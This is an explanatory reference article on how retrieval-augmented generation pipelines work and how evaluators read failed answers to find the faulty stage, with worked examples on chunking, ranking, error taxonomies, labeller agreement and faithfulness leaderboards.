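# Safety Risks of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and How Reading Examples Exposes Them

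## How a retrieval module works and where it can cause harm

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method in which a language model answers questions using a chosen collection of documents. A search program finds passages that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from the question and the passages. Organisations use RAG when the answer is in text that the model never saw in training or that has changed since. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists medical question answering, legal drafting, teaching chatbots and summaries of financial reports among the applications of RAG.

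The RAG module is the part of a retrieval-augmented generation system that stores documents, fetches passages for a question and gives them to a language model. The document store, also called a corpus or knowledge base, is the collection it can search. The retriever ranks pieces of those documents by relevance and returns the top few, and the generator is the language model that writes the answer. A grounded answer is one that the designers intend the generator to base on the retrieved passages, whether or not it does.

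Without a RAG module, a model has only its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and can state without a retrieved passage. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, point out that this knowledge stops updating when training ends and cannot include a client's files or yesterday's news. Further training on the new text is sometimes possible, but it requires access to the model's weights, which vendors of closed models do not provide, and it can damage the model's existing abilities.

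### One question through the pipeline

Suppose a shop has a long staff handbook, and a new employee types, "What is the deadline for a customer refund?" The handbook states the current rule in this sentence: "A buyer may send goods back within 30 days of delivery and receive the full price."

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the handbook into chunks, pieces of text that it will index and fetch as units. The simplest way is to cut after a fixed number of words, with some overlap between neighbours, but this can separate text that belongs together. Suppose the heading "Goods bought in the sale" ends one chunk and the rule beneath it, "no money back after 7 days", opens the next. If the second chunk is fetched alone, the rule seems to cover all goods. *An End-to-End Ukrainian RAG for Local Deployment* (2026) describes this loss of connection between a chunk and its document as a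 common problem with chunking. One remedy that Tang and colleagues describe, late chunking, runs the whole document through an encoder before dividing the result, so that each piece keeps some information about the surrounding text. Another remedy is to have a language model choose where to cut.

The software then builds an index. A word index records which chunks contain which words, and the standard formula for ranking with it is BM25, which came out of search research in the 1970s and 1980s. For a question Q and a chunk D it adds up one term for each word t in the question:

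```
score(D, Q) = sum over t of  IDF(t) · f · (k1 + 1) / (f + k1 · (1 − b + b · |D| / avg))

IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))
```

Here f is the number of times t occurs in the chunk, |D| is the chunk's length, avg is the average chunk length, N is the number of chunks and n is the number that contain t. The constant k1 is usually between 1.2 and 2, and b is usually 0.75. The IDF factor gives rare words more weight. If the handbook has 500 chunks, of which 10 contain "refund", 5 contain "deadline" and 490 contain "the", the words' weights are about 3.87, 4.51 and 0.02. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. In a chunk of average length with k1 at 1.2, a second "refund" raises that word's contribution by 37.5%, and further repetitions can't raise it above 2.2 times the contribution of a single occurrence.

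For the employee's question, the rule about returns scores almost nothing because it contains neither "refund" nor "deadline". The chunk "The deadline for a refund of travel expenses is 60 days after the trip" scores about 8.4 from those two words alone, so the wrong chunk ranks higher.

A vector index can find the right chunk even when its wording differs from the question's. A neural network turns the question and each chunk into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The retriever multiplies each chunk's list by the question's, number by number, and ranks the chunks by the sum of the products, called the inner product. "Send goods back" and "receive the full price" have embeddings similar to that of "customer refund", so the right rule moves to the top. However, Tang and colleagues consider word matching safer for rare strings such as identifiers,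 proper names and code. An employee who asks about form RF-204, for example, needs that exact form.

Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the lists. Reciprocal rank fusion, a common way of merging, scores each chunk by dividing one by its rank in each list and adding the results. If the travel chunk comes first by words and third by vectors, it gets 1 + 1/3, or 1.33. If the returns chunk comes twentieth by words and first by vectors, it gets 1/20 + 1, or 1.05. The wrong chunk still leads, but both are now near the top, and a reranker can put them in order. A reranker is usually a slower model that reads the question and one chunk together, so it is practical only for a short list of candidates. It has a fair chance of separating staff travel from customer returns because it compares the question and the chunk directly, instead of comparing separate summaries of them. The pipeline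 in *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also removes duplicates before reranking and keeps the five best chunks.

Some systems rewrite the question before searching. In one technique that Tang and colleagues cover, a model drafts a hypothetical answer and searches with that instead. The idea is that documents resemble answers more than they resemble questions. But the draft can mislead the search. In the handbook case, if the draft contains "14 days", the search may favour an old edition with that figure over the current one.

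Next comes the prompt. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, write the whole process as

```
r = G(i + D_k + q)
```

where G is the generator, i an instruction, D_k the top k passages, q the question and r the response. The plus sign stands for joining pieces of text according to a template. For the same model without retrieval the formula is

```
r = G(i' + q)
```

with a different instruction i'. G is identical in both lines. Whatever retrieval does to an answer, good or bad, it does through the text of the prompt.

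The instruction i is short, but its wording matters. An and colleagues give this sample: "Answer the following question. You should only use the following documents." They also tested a version that allowed the model to use its own knowledge. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) passed five chunks at a time to OpenAI's GPT-5, using a template that asks for an answer based on the context but leaves out the word "only".

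The generator then produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on the prompt and the tokens before it. No step in this process checks a sentence against the passages before it is output. The passages and the model's parametric knowledge can each make different continuations more likely, and the finished sentence doesn't show which had more influence.

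A citation does not prove that the model took its answer from the cited passage, because the model usually writes the citations along with the answer. The prompt contains numbered passages and an instruction to put a number after each claim. Tang and colleagues observe that a citation may only supply a source for an answer the model already had. To find out what happened, an evaluator needs the trace, which is the saved record of one run's question, retrieved passages, ranking, prompt and answer. The *Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework* pipeline saves its ranked chunks and answers to files for this purpose, and later checks each claim against the saved chunks without searching again.

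In newer systems, the model often runs the search itself, deciding whether to search, what words to use, and when to stop. Tang and colleagues call this agentic RAG and stress that the stages stay the same but their order is no longer fixed in advance. An agent that finds the travel rule first might stop there, or it might detect the mismatch and search again for "returns".

### Where the method came from

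The name goes back to Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, most of them at Facebook AI Research. They cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words, indexed them as vectors, and connected the index to BART, a text-generating model with 400 million parameters. Their design differed from the usual one today. Instead of putting all passages into one prompt, it joined each passage z to the question x separately and weighted the results by the retriever's own probabilities. In the simpler of their two versions, the probability of an answer y was

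```
p(y | x) ≈ sum over the top k passages z of  p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)
```

They also trained the generator and the question encoder together, whereas most current systems leave the language model as it is.

People had plausible reasons to hope that retrieval would make answers safer. Lewis and colleagues expected a model grounded more firmly in factual text to "hallucinate" less. They also valued a memory that people can read and edit. When the shop changes its refund rule, someone can replace a page instead of retraining the model. An and colleagues add that many people would expect less harmful answers if the passages shape the answer and the operator keeps harmful text out of the store.

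All of this assumes that the answer comes from the passages and that the passages are sound. The formula guarantees neither, and Lewis and colleagues warned that any outside source "will probably never be entirely factual".

### Supported claims and correct claims

Judging the refund answer takes two checks, one against the retrieved passages and one against the world. A supported claim is a claim that follows from the retrieved passages, which does not make it true. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, built this separation into their labelling. One annotator judged whether each sentence of an answer agreed with the documents, and another then judged whether it was factually right, with web searches and reference works to hand. Two labels make four combinations. For the handbook question, where the rule in force is 30 days, they look like this:

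| | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The retriever returns the current rule. The answer is "30 days". | The retriever returns last year's edition, which gives 14 days. The answer is "14 days". |
| Unsupported | The retriever returns only the travel chunk. The answer is "30 days", a common period among shops that the model picked up in training. | The retriever returns only the travel chunk. The answer is "60 days". |

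"60 days" belongs in the bottom right cell even though it appears in the passage. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a model that picks some entity out of the passages and so gives an answer that is faithful to them but wrong for the question. On that reading, "60 days" would belong one cell higher. But when the evaluator writes the claim out in full, "A customer has 60 days to claim a refund" does not follow from a rule about travel expenses. Ma and colleagues give a similar example, in which a document correctly gives 1949 as the year the novel *1984* was published, but the answer gives 1949 as the year Orwell wrote it, which does not follow from the document.

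Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved passages support. Suppose the system replies that customers have 30 days, that the period runs from delivery, and that the shop also refunds postage. The returns rule supports the first two claims but doesn't mention postage, so faithfulness is two thirds. *Listen to the Context* (2025) scores answers to climate questions this way. It also checks them against the whole document store and counts agreement as factuality, assuming the store contains the relevant truth. That assumption is reasonable for a well-kept collection, but if the store still held last year's handbook with its 14-day limit, an answer of "14 days" would count as factual.

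In a system that works from sources, a hallucination is a claim that the answer presents as sourced but the retrieved passages do not support. Both cells in the bottom row qualify. Fadeeva and colleagues object to this usage and reserve the word for false claims, since a true statement from outside the passages misleads nobody. They have a point about harm, because the employee who reads "30 days" serves the customer correctly. But that answer was right by luck. If the shop moves to 45 days and updates its handbook, an answer from the passages will change, while one from parametric knowledge will stay at 30. The source-based definition is more useful for finding which part of a system failed, provided that somebody also checks whether the claims are true.

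### Abstention and refusal

A system can also decline to answer, either because the evidence is missing or insufficient (abstention) or because the request is harmful (refusal). Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*. They also count false premises and underspecified questions as grounds for abstention, and they note that a model may refuse a request it is able to carry out.

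*Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), uses "abstention" more loosely, to include refusals. In its scheme, a system declines fully when any one of three scores falls to zero. The scores measure whether the question has an answer, how confident the model is, and whether the question and response fit human values. A single term is enough for a designer who only wants to know when to withhold an answer, but someone reading failed answers can't tell the cause from it. If the returns page is missing from the document store, "I cannot find a refund deadline in the handbook" is an abstention, and adding the page should fix it. If an employee asks how to backdate a receipt so that a late refund goes through, "I can't help with that" is a refusal, and the system should still refuse whatever pages are added.

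Declining to answer can also be a mistake. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question answering on company documents, counts a response as faithful but incorrect when it states that evidence is missing for a question that does have an answer. Such a response makes no unsupported claim, but an employee who asked about a deadline, for example, still doesn't learn the date.

### Where harm can arise

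Ni and colleagues observe that retrieving passages, adding them to the prompt and generating an answer each bring their own problems, and that an outside store creates new ways for attackers to enter the system and for private data to be exposed. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sorts defences in much the same order, starting with the integrity of the store, followed by retrieval, generation and access control. In the table below, a leak means that stored text appears in an answer to someone who should not see it.

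| Part | What can go wrong | In the handbook case |
|---|---|---|
| Store | It holds outdated, false or harmful text, or a document that an attacker planted. | Last year's edition is still there and gives 14 days. |
| Retriever | It misses the right chunk or prefers a wrong one. | The travel rule outranks the returns rule. |
| Generator | It misreads a passage, adds unsupported claims, or complies with a request it should refuse. | The answer promises a refund of postage. |
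| Citation | It points to a passage that does not support the sentence. | "30 days" carries a link to the travel page. |
| Reader's permissions | The module fetches text that this reader has no right to see, and a leak follows. | A question about refunds brings up a note on a named customer's dispute. |

A single bad answer can involve several rows. If the old edition is still in the store and the retriever ranks it first, the generator can repeat it accurately and link to it correctly. The employee then reads "14 days" next to a source and has little reason to doubt it. Deleting the old edition would fix that answer, but making the generator more faithful to its sources would only make it repeat the error more reliably.

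## Reading failed answers and finding the part at fault

An accuracy score shows how many of a system's answers are wrong, but not which part to repair. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates two kinds of failure that lower the score equally, so someone has to look at the case to tell them apart. If no retrieved chunk comes from the right source, the retriever or the index probably needs work. If the right passage was in the prompt but the answer is still wrong, the problem is more likely in the prompt or the model.

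Qualitative evaluation means judging a system by reading individual answers with their traces and describing what went wrong and why. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) did this for a pipeline like those that companies run. The pipeline split documents into overlapping chunks of 128 tokens, retrieved eight chunks per question by vector search, and used a reranker to choose five, from which Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the answer. The main test set was DragonBall, with 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine. Llama-3-8B is a small model from 2024, so their error counts come from an old system, but their way of reading answers also works for newer ones.

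### One failed answer, step by step

One test question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The system answered, "Due to its geographical location, climate, and topography." The test set's reference answer is that the country faces the Pacific Ocean, where 60% of the world's typhoons form. Anyone who saw only these two answers would probably blame the model for being vague.

To find the part at fault, the evaluator needs a saved trace that includes both the chunks the retriever returned and the shorter list the reranker passed on, because a chunk can get lost at either step. The evaluator also needs the document store as it was when the question was asked.

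The next step is to compare the answer with the passages and the reference. One retrieved chunk included the statement that the Philippines' exposure to natural disasters is due to its location, so part of the vague answer had a source. The fact about the Pacific was in a chunk the retriever did not return. That chunk begins, "In addition, the country faces the Pacific Ocean". It never names the Philippines, and the retriever gave it a low score.

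The evaluator describes the fault in ordinary words, such as "The chunk with the reason says 'the country' instead of 'the Philippines', so the search missed it." Social scientists call this open coding, which *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) defines as labelling the salient meanings in a document with descriptive tags. This takes longer than ticking boxes on a ready-made list, but such a list contains only the faults that somebody has already thought of. In this example, a note that just said "hallucination" would have left out why the search missed the chunk.

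After a few dozen notes, some start to look alike. In the shop handbook from the previous section, a cut separated the heading "Goods bought in the sale" from the rule beneath it. That note belongs with the one on the Philippines, because both cuts removed the words that show what the text is about. Leung and colleagues call this type context mismatch. Reading can stop when new cases no longer produce new types. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of coding agents, used a threshold of two batches of 50 traces in a row with no new types.

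The evaluator then looks for the earliest stage that went wrong. In the typhoon case, the answer is vague because the retriever missed a chunk, and the retriever missed it because of where the software had cut the text. Leung and colleagues therefore classify the case as a chunking failure. They choose the earliest stage because errors propagate, so even a better model couldn't have reported a fact that never reached it. The evaluator can test this diagnosis by putting the country's name back into the chunk and running the question again. If the retriever now finds the chunk but the answer is just as vague, the model is also at fault.

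A second person should label the same cases without seeing the first person's labels, because one reader's habits can easily be mistaken for facts about the system. After the two resolve their disagreements, the team fixes the most common faults, reruns the questions and reads the new failures.

Some teams give part of this reading to language models. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) used five models to write the first descriptions and then merged the results, partly to avoid depending on the researchers' intuition. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of failures reported by users of open models, used only human labelling, on the grounds that new kinds of failure are often absent from a model's training data. The second argument seems stronger for a first reading, when the types of failure haven't been defined yet. Once people have defined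 them, the task is easier for a model but still difficult, as the figures below show.

### Sixteen types of error

Leung and colleagues arrived at 16 types, which they grouped by the stage that causes them:

| Stage | Types of error |
|---|---|
| Chunking | Overchunking (pieces too small); underchunking (pieces that mix several topics); context mismatch |
| Retrieval | Missed retrieval; low relevance; semantic drift (chunks match the keywords but not the intent) |
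| Reranking | Low recall (a needed chunk is dropped); low precision (an irrelevant chunk is ranked high) |
| Generation | Abstention failure (answering when the evidence is missing); fabricated content; parametric overreliance; incomplete answer; misinterpretation; contextual misalignment (true but beside the question); chronological inconsistency; numerical error |

Answers that look alike can belong in different rows. One question was what platform the company Sunrise Holidays introduced in April 2019, and the system replied that the platform was not specified. Another was whether H. Price or G. Torres had received the longer prison sentence. The system answered Torres, with four years, and added that the context did not mention Price's sentence, which was eight years. In both cases a reader might suspect that the model had overlooked something in its prompt.

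In both cases, the model did not receive the text it needed. In the Sunrise case, the chunk began with a reference to "this user-friendly platform" but left out the sentence with the words "online booking platform", an error called overchunking. In the Price case, the retriever found the right chunk, but the reranker placed it too low to reach the model. Finer chunking would not help in the Price case, and passing on more chunks would help in the Sunrise case only if one of them contained the missing sentence.

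The earliest-stage rule misses a second fault in the Price answer. With one sentence length missing, the model had no basis for saying whose was longer and should have declined to compare them. The Sunrise answer was a reasonable report of what the model had been given. This difference matters a great deal for safety because someone who reads "Torres" has no reason to look elsewhere, as they would after reading "not specified". It would be sensible to record where the trouble began in each case and whether a later stage could have stopped it.

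Some faults are visible without a trace. Asked whether Green Fields or JetWing changed its board earlier, the system chose Green Fields, giving December 2021 for Green Fields and October 2021 for JetWing. The answer contradicts itself, and the authors file it under generation as a chronological inconsistency. (JetWing's true date was September.)

In other cases, the part at fault is open to dispute. When asked which stock exchange Retail Emporium trades on, the system answered the New York Stock Exchange. The documents did not contain the answer, but irrelevant chunks that mentioned New York had ranked highly. Leung and colleagues use this example to illustrate low precision in the reranker. It could just as well illustrate abstention failure, because the reranker had to return five chunks whether or not any were useful.

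This also affects how to read their finding that fabricated content was rare. Their automatic labeller, described below, gave it as the main error type in only 34 of 832 failures on the English questions, or 4%. They conclude that retrieval and chunking errors may deserve more attention than they get. That may be right, but the label "fabricated content" applies only when the documents contain an answer to the question and no earlier stage is to blame. The claim about the New York Stock Exchange is a hallucination in the sense used in this reference, but it is counted under reranking. So the 4% is not an estimate of how often the system made unsupported claims.

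An earlier and shorter list came from Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024), in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*. They drew on three systems: a tool for reviewing research papers, a tutor for university students, and a biomedical question-answering system that they tested with 1,000 questions. The seven points are:

- the documents do not contain the answer, but the system gives one anyway
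- the right document ranks too low
- the system retrieves the right document but leaves it out of the prompt
- the model fails to extract an answer that is in the prompt
- the answer has the wrong format
- the answer is too general or too specific
- the answer is incomplete

Leung and colleagues object that earlier lists came from basic pipelines and so missed whole classes of error, especially in the stages before generation. The seven points don't include chunking, for example. But Leung and colleagues deliberately exclude faults in the documents and attacks on the system, while Barnett and colleagues count gaps in the document store. Last year's refund rule, still in the handbook store, would fit none of the 16 types, and neither would a planted document or a leak. An evaluator looking for these can use the same procedure, but has to compare the answer with something other than a reference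 answer, such as a list of who may read which file.

### Do two labellers agree?

Reading is slow, so Leung and colleagues also wrote a program, RAGEC, to label failures automatically. In its first step, OpenAI's GPT-4o compares each answer with the reference. GPT-4o flagged 832 of the 3,108 English answers as wrong. The researchers read 406 of these and confirmed that 377 (92.9%) were wrong. They did all the annotation themselves instead of hiring crowd workers because annotators had to know what each stage does.

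RAGEC then works backwards from the answer to find the stage at fault. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, picks out the chunks needed to answer the question. If more than half of them reached the generator, RAGEC attributes the failure to the generator. Otherwise, if the reranker dropped any needed chunk that the retriever had found, RAGEC attributes the failure to the reranker. If not, it checks how many of the question's concepts appear in the needed chunks. It attributes the failure to chunking if fewer than 80% appear, and to the retriever otherwise. GPT-4o-mini then chooses an error type within that stage ten times, and RAGEC keeps the most frequent choice.

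The program chose the same stage as the human annotators in 57.8% of cases and the same error type in 40.3%. Simpler designs matched the annotators' stage less often. A single prompt containing everything did so in 41.1% of cases. A version that started at chunking and worked forwards did so in 47.5%, but could not correctly identify chunking errors. Repeating the question ten times gives little protection against this kind of mistake. All ten votes agreed in 388 of the 832 failures, but agreement shows only that the model was consistent.

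The figure of 57.8% still flatters the program, because two labellers who chose at random would sometimes agree as well. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement between two labellers after subtracting the agreement expected by chance, as a share of the most that could remain:

```
kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)
```

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. Leung and colleagues do not give a kappa, but it follows from their counts for the 377 confirmed errors:

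| Human label | RAGEC: chunking | RAGEC: retrieval | RAGEC: reranking | RAGEC: generation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 49 | 13 | 5 | 10 | 77 |
| Retrieval | 24 | 85 | 12 | 40 | 161 |
| Reranking | 6 | 8 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
| Generation | 4 | 21 | 6 | 62 | 93 |
| Total | 83 | 127 | 45 | 122 | 377 |

The cases of agreement are on the diagonal, so p_o is (49 + 85 + 22 + 62) / 377 = 218 / 377 = 0.578.

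For p_e, suppose that both labellers kept their overall habits but assigned labels without looking at the cases. The humans chose "chunking" in 77 of 377 cases and RAGEC in 83 of 377. They would then both choose it in 77/377 × 83/377 of cases, or about 4.5%. The same calculation for all four stages gives

```
p_e = (77·83 + 161·127 + 46·45 + 93·122) / 377²
    = 40,254 / 142,129
    = 0.283

kappa = (0.578 − 0.283) / (1 − 0.283) = 0.41
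```

RAGEC's agreement was therefore about 41% of the way from chance to perfect, which is at the bottom of the "moderate" band on the widely used Landis and Koch scale.

The table shows the direction of the disagreements, which a single number does not. In 40 cases the humans assigned the error to retrieval and RAGEC assigned it to generation, while the reverse happened in 21. A team that relied on the program would spend more effort on the model than the human labels justify. The "more than half" rule may be one cause. If a question needs three chunks and two of them arrive, RAGEC assigns the error to the generator even when the third held the key fact. Some of the disagreement also comes from definitions. When the documents contain no answer to a question, RAGEC assigns the error to the generator, yet the paper's examples of unanswerable questions include one under chunking and one under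 reranking.

Two people can disagree just as badly if they haven't agreed on the types first. For *TeXFix-Bench* (2026), two annotators described 168 faults in LaTeX documents in their own words, with no shared list of types. One used 22 labels and the other used 120 phrases. After the phrases were merged into 18 categories, kappa was only 0.34. By contrast, the annotators for *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* labelled 50 cases as a trial, discussed every difference until they agreed on how to apply the types, and then reached a kappa above 0.92. The material was different, so the gap isn't all due to the discussion. Still, it seems right to describe faults freely first, then define each type in writing, and then label independently. In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025), the two people who labelled each case then tried to settle any disagreement between themselves.

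High agreement shows that the definitions are clear enough for different people to apply the same way. It does not prove that the labels are correct, since two people can make the same mistake.

Kappa is especially useful for rare harms, where raw agreement can be almost meaningless. Suppose two people check the same 100 answers for leaks, and each marks five, with no overlap. They agree on 90% of the answers, but the agreement expected by chance is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, or 90.5%. Kappa is therefore about −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

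### Repairing the system and reading again

Leung and colleagues used the labels to choose their fixes. Context mismatch accounted for most of the chunking errors, so they cut documents between sentences instead of at a fixed length, keeping the chunks about the same size. They also retrieved more chunks and passed more of them to the generator. Errors fell from 832 to 534, and the share of correct answers rose from about 73% to 83%.

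Both totals rely on GPT-4o's judgement, and about 7% of the flagged answers that the authors checked were not wrong. That error rate is too small to explain a 36% fall. But the authors read only flagged answers, so both totals omit any wrong answers that GPT-4o failed to flag. Barnett and colleagues were more careful and also read a sample of the answers that their automatic check had passed. They found the check harsher than human readers, though they warn that the readers were not biomedical experts and the model may have had more relevant knowledge. The later section on rates covers how to correct a model judge's totals.

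The changes within the total are more informative. By RAGEC's labels, chunking errors fell from 239 to 88, retrieval errors from 262 to 130 and reranking errors from 59 to 28. Generation errors rose slightly, from 272 to 288, and fabricated content rose from 34 to 53. There are at least two possible explanations for these increases. Some questions that used to fail at an early stage may now reach the generator with the right chunks and fail there, or the additional chunks may have made the generator's task harder. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* suggests the second as a reason why better retrieval does not always improve answers. The labels for single error types are too unreliable to distinguish these explanations from counts alone, but reading the 53 cases next to their earlier traces would help.

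Repairing a failed answer can also test whether the diagnosis was sound. *Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses failed runs in systems where the model runs several searches in a row. It first checks whether the answer is right in substance but in the wrong form. If not, it checks whether the retrieved passages contained enough to answer the question. If they did, the reasoning was at fault; if not, it checks whether the search query was sensible. A sensible query that found nothing points to the retriever, while a query built on an invented name or a false assumption points to the reasoning before it.

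The system keeps everything before the earliest fault and redoes the rest. It repaired 22.1% of the failed answers when the diagnosis matched the reference label and 10.5% when it did not. Correctly diagnosed cases may be easier to repair, although the gap appeared for every type of fault. Even with a matching diagnosis, nearly four in five answers stayed wrong, so finding the fault is clearly not enough to ensure a repair. The reference labels came from another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, rather than from people, and the models tested were small, with about eight billion parameters.

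### When one search leads to another

The earliest fault is hardest to find in these multi-step systems, because each search depends on the results of the one before. In ordinary failures nobody knows the true cause, so a label can't be checked. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, therefore created the faults themselves. They let a model start answering a question that needed two or three searches, changed the evidence at one known step, and let the model continue from there. If the final answer was wrong, they tested whether various methods could identify the altered step.

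One of their questions asked for the president of the country that had set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with the birth country of a man named Satyo Husodo. In the unaltered run, Claude Haiku 4.5 found that Husodo was born in Indonesia, that the other country was East Timor, and that its president was Francisco Guterres. The researchers then replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in the evidence at the second step. The model continued and answered that the president's name was not provided. A model judge that read the whole trace attributed the error to the third step, where the name was missing, and another method attributed it to the first, although the error was in the second.

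Across the experiments, the judge identified the right step in 25% to 57% of failures, depending on the kind of fault and its position, even though it was given the correct answer. A simple rule that selects the earliest step with weak support for the final answer did no better than always choosing the first step. In the main experiment, the rule chose the first step in 96% of failures, so it was usually right when the fault was there and never right when the fault came later.

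The method that succeeded in the Husodo case repairs one step at a time, leaves the others as they were, and checks whether the answer comes out right. For altered facts at the second step, it found 59% of the faults, against 49% for the judge, but with only 51 cases, that difference could easily be due to chance. Pothuru and colleagues did not test human readers, who might do better. But a person reading such a trace faces the same difficulty, because the evidence may run out at a different step from the one that caused the failure. The reader's label is therefore a hypothesis until someone repairs the suspected step and runs the rest again.

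### Why published analyses blame different parts

Studies have reached contradictory conclusions about which part of a RAG system usually fails. In *FAIR-RAG*, Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli (2025) analysed 200 errors from a system that searches repeatedly until it judges its evidence sufficient. A model sorted the errors and human experts checked the result. In *TASR-RAG*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) inspected failures by hand in a system that breaks questions and documents into short statements of fact and matches them. Their error analysis does not include the number of cases. The table compares both analyses with the figures from Leung and colleagues.

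| Analysis | Labelled by | Shares of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Leung and colleagues, English DragonBall, 377 errors | The authors | Retrieval 43%, generation 25%, chunking 20%, reranking 12% |
| The same test set, 832 errors | RAGEC | Generation 33%, retrieval 31%, chunking 29%, reranking 7% |
| Chinese DragonBall, 1,284 errors | RAGEC | Reranking 31%, generation 29%, retrieval 25%, chunking 15% |
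| CLAPnq, 1,222 errors | RAGEC | Generation 76%, retrieval 22%, reranking 2%, chunking 0% |
| Aghajani Asl and colleagues, 200 errors | A model, checked by experts | The system's own control logic 36.5%, retrieval 32.5%, generation 31.0% |
| Sun and colleagues, number not given | People | After retrieval and reranking 64.5%, matching and reranking 35.5% |

The high figure from Sun and colleagues is largely a result of which cases they chose. To isolate the faults of their own method, they inspected only failures in which the right evidence was among the retrieved documents, so their sample could not include failures of the first search. Applying the same restriction to the human labels from Leung and colleagues would remove the chunking and retrieval errors, leaving 139 cases, of which 93 are generation errors. The generator's share would rise from 25% to 67%, even though the system and its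 answers had not changed.

The test set also affects which errors appear. CLAPnq, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, has documents already divided into self-contained paragraphs, which explains why RAGEC found no chunking errors there. Aghajani Asl and colleagues took equal numbers of errors from four test sets, and a different mixture of questions would have changed their totals. In TriviaQA, which is full of obscure facts, nearly half of the failures were retrieval failures. In the other three, whose questions require several linked facts, 28% to 32% of the failures were wrong judgements about whether the evidence was sufficient.

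Changes to the pipeline also change each part's share of the errors, even for a part that nobody has touched. After the repairs by Leung and colleagues, generation accounted for 54% of the remaining errors, up from 33%. The generator was the same model and made only 16 more errors than before, so its share grew mainly because there were fewer errors elsewhere.

Studies don't even use the same names for the parts. Aghajani Asl and colleagues identify facts missing from the document collection as the main cause of retrieval failure, but Leung and colleagues leave out this kind of fault. One analysis counts breaking a question into the wrong sub-questions as a fault of the control logic, while Sun and colleagues include it under generation. To compare two systems fairly, the same people would have to label traces from both, using one set of definitions and one rule for choosing cases.

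## Unsupported and false answers when evidence is misread, missing or wrong

An evaluator needs to check whether the retrieved passages contain the answer before judging what the model wrote, because that determines how the model should respond. *Sufficient Context* (Joren et al., 2025) bases its analysis of RAG errors on this check. Passages are sufficient if a reader could get a definite answer to the question from them. The check needs only the question and the passages, so a team can apply it to questions from real users, which have no reference answers.

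The check distinguishes errors that look the same. In the case from the previous section, the prompt didn't include Price's prison sentence, so the model's mistake was to answer at all. If the prompt had included both prison sentences, the same answer, "Torres", would have been a misreading. The check also identifies correct answers that the passages don't support. But passages can be sufficient to answer a question and still be false, like last year's edition of the shop handbook, which is wrong about refunds.

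### Sufficient evidence that the model misreads

Suppose the prompt contains the current rule, "A buyer may send goods back within 30 days of delivery", and the system answers, "You have 30 days from the date of purchase." The number of days is right but the start date is wrong, so a customer whose parcel took ten days to arrive would think the deadline was ten days earlier than it is.

Two public leaderboards measure different aspects of how well models keep to a supplied text. FACTS Grounding, run by Google, gives a model a document and a request that needs a long answer. To pass, the answer must deal with the request comprehensively, and the document must support everything in it (Google DeepMind, 2024). In the original version, three models from different companies judged the answers, because a model may favour answers from models in its own family.

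On one of the four factuality tests in Google's *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on 74.2% of requests, GPT-5 on 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro on 69.0% and Grok 4 on 54.7%. Gemini 3 Pro had the best total over all four tests, but on this one it scored about five points below its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. By March 2026 GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko. OpenAI has released newer models since, so the top score has probably changed.

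It would be a mistake to conclude that GPT-5.2 makes unsupported claims 24% of the time. An answer also fails if every sentence has support but part of the request goes unanswered. And one unsupported claim is enough to fail a long answer. If an answer makes 20 claims and each has an independent 1.4% chance of lacking support, the chance that at least one does is

```
1 − 0.986^20 = 0.25
```

So about a quarter of answers can fail even when the failure rate per claim is very low. The rate per answer may matter more to a reader who acts on the whole answer.

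The other leaderboard comes from Vectara, a company that sells RAG software. Each model summarises articles from a collection that Vectara keeps private. A detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The leaderboard therefore again counts whole summaries, not single claims. The task includes no question, so it doesn't test a central part of RAG, which is deciding whether the text contains the answer.

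Hallucination detectors also make mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduces FaithJudge to address the limits of existing detectors. FaithJudge is a model judge that uses a pool of human-labelled hallucinations. The paper also adds question answering and generating text from data tables to the tasks in its leaderboard.

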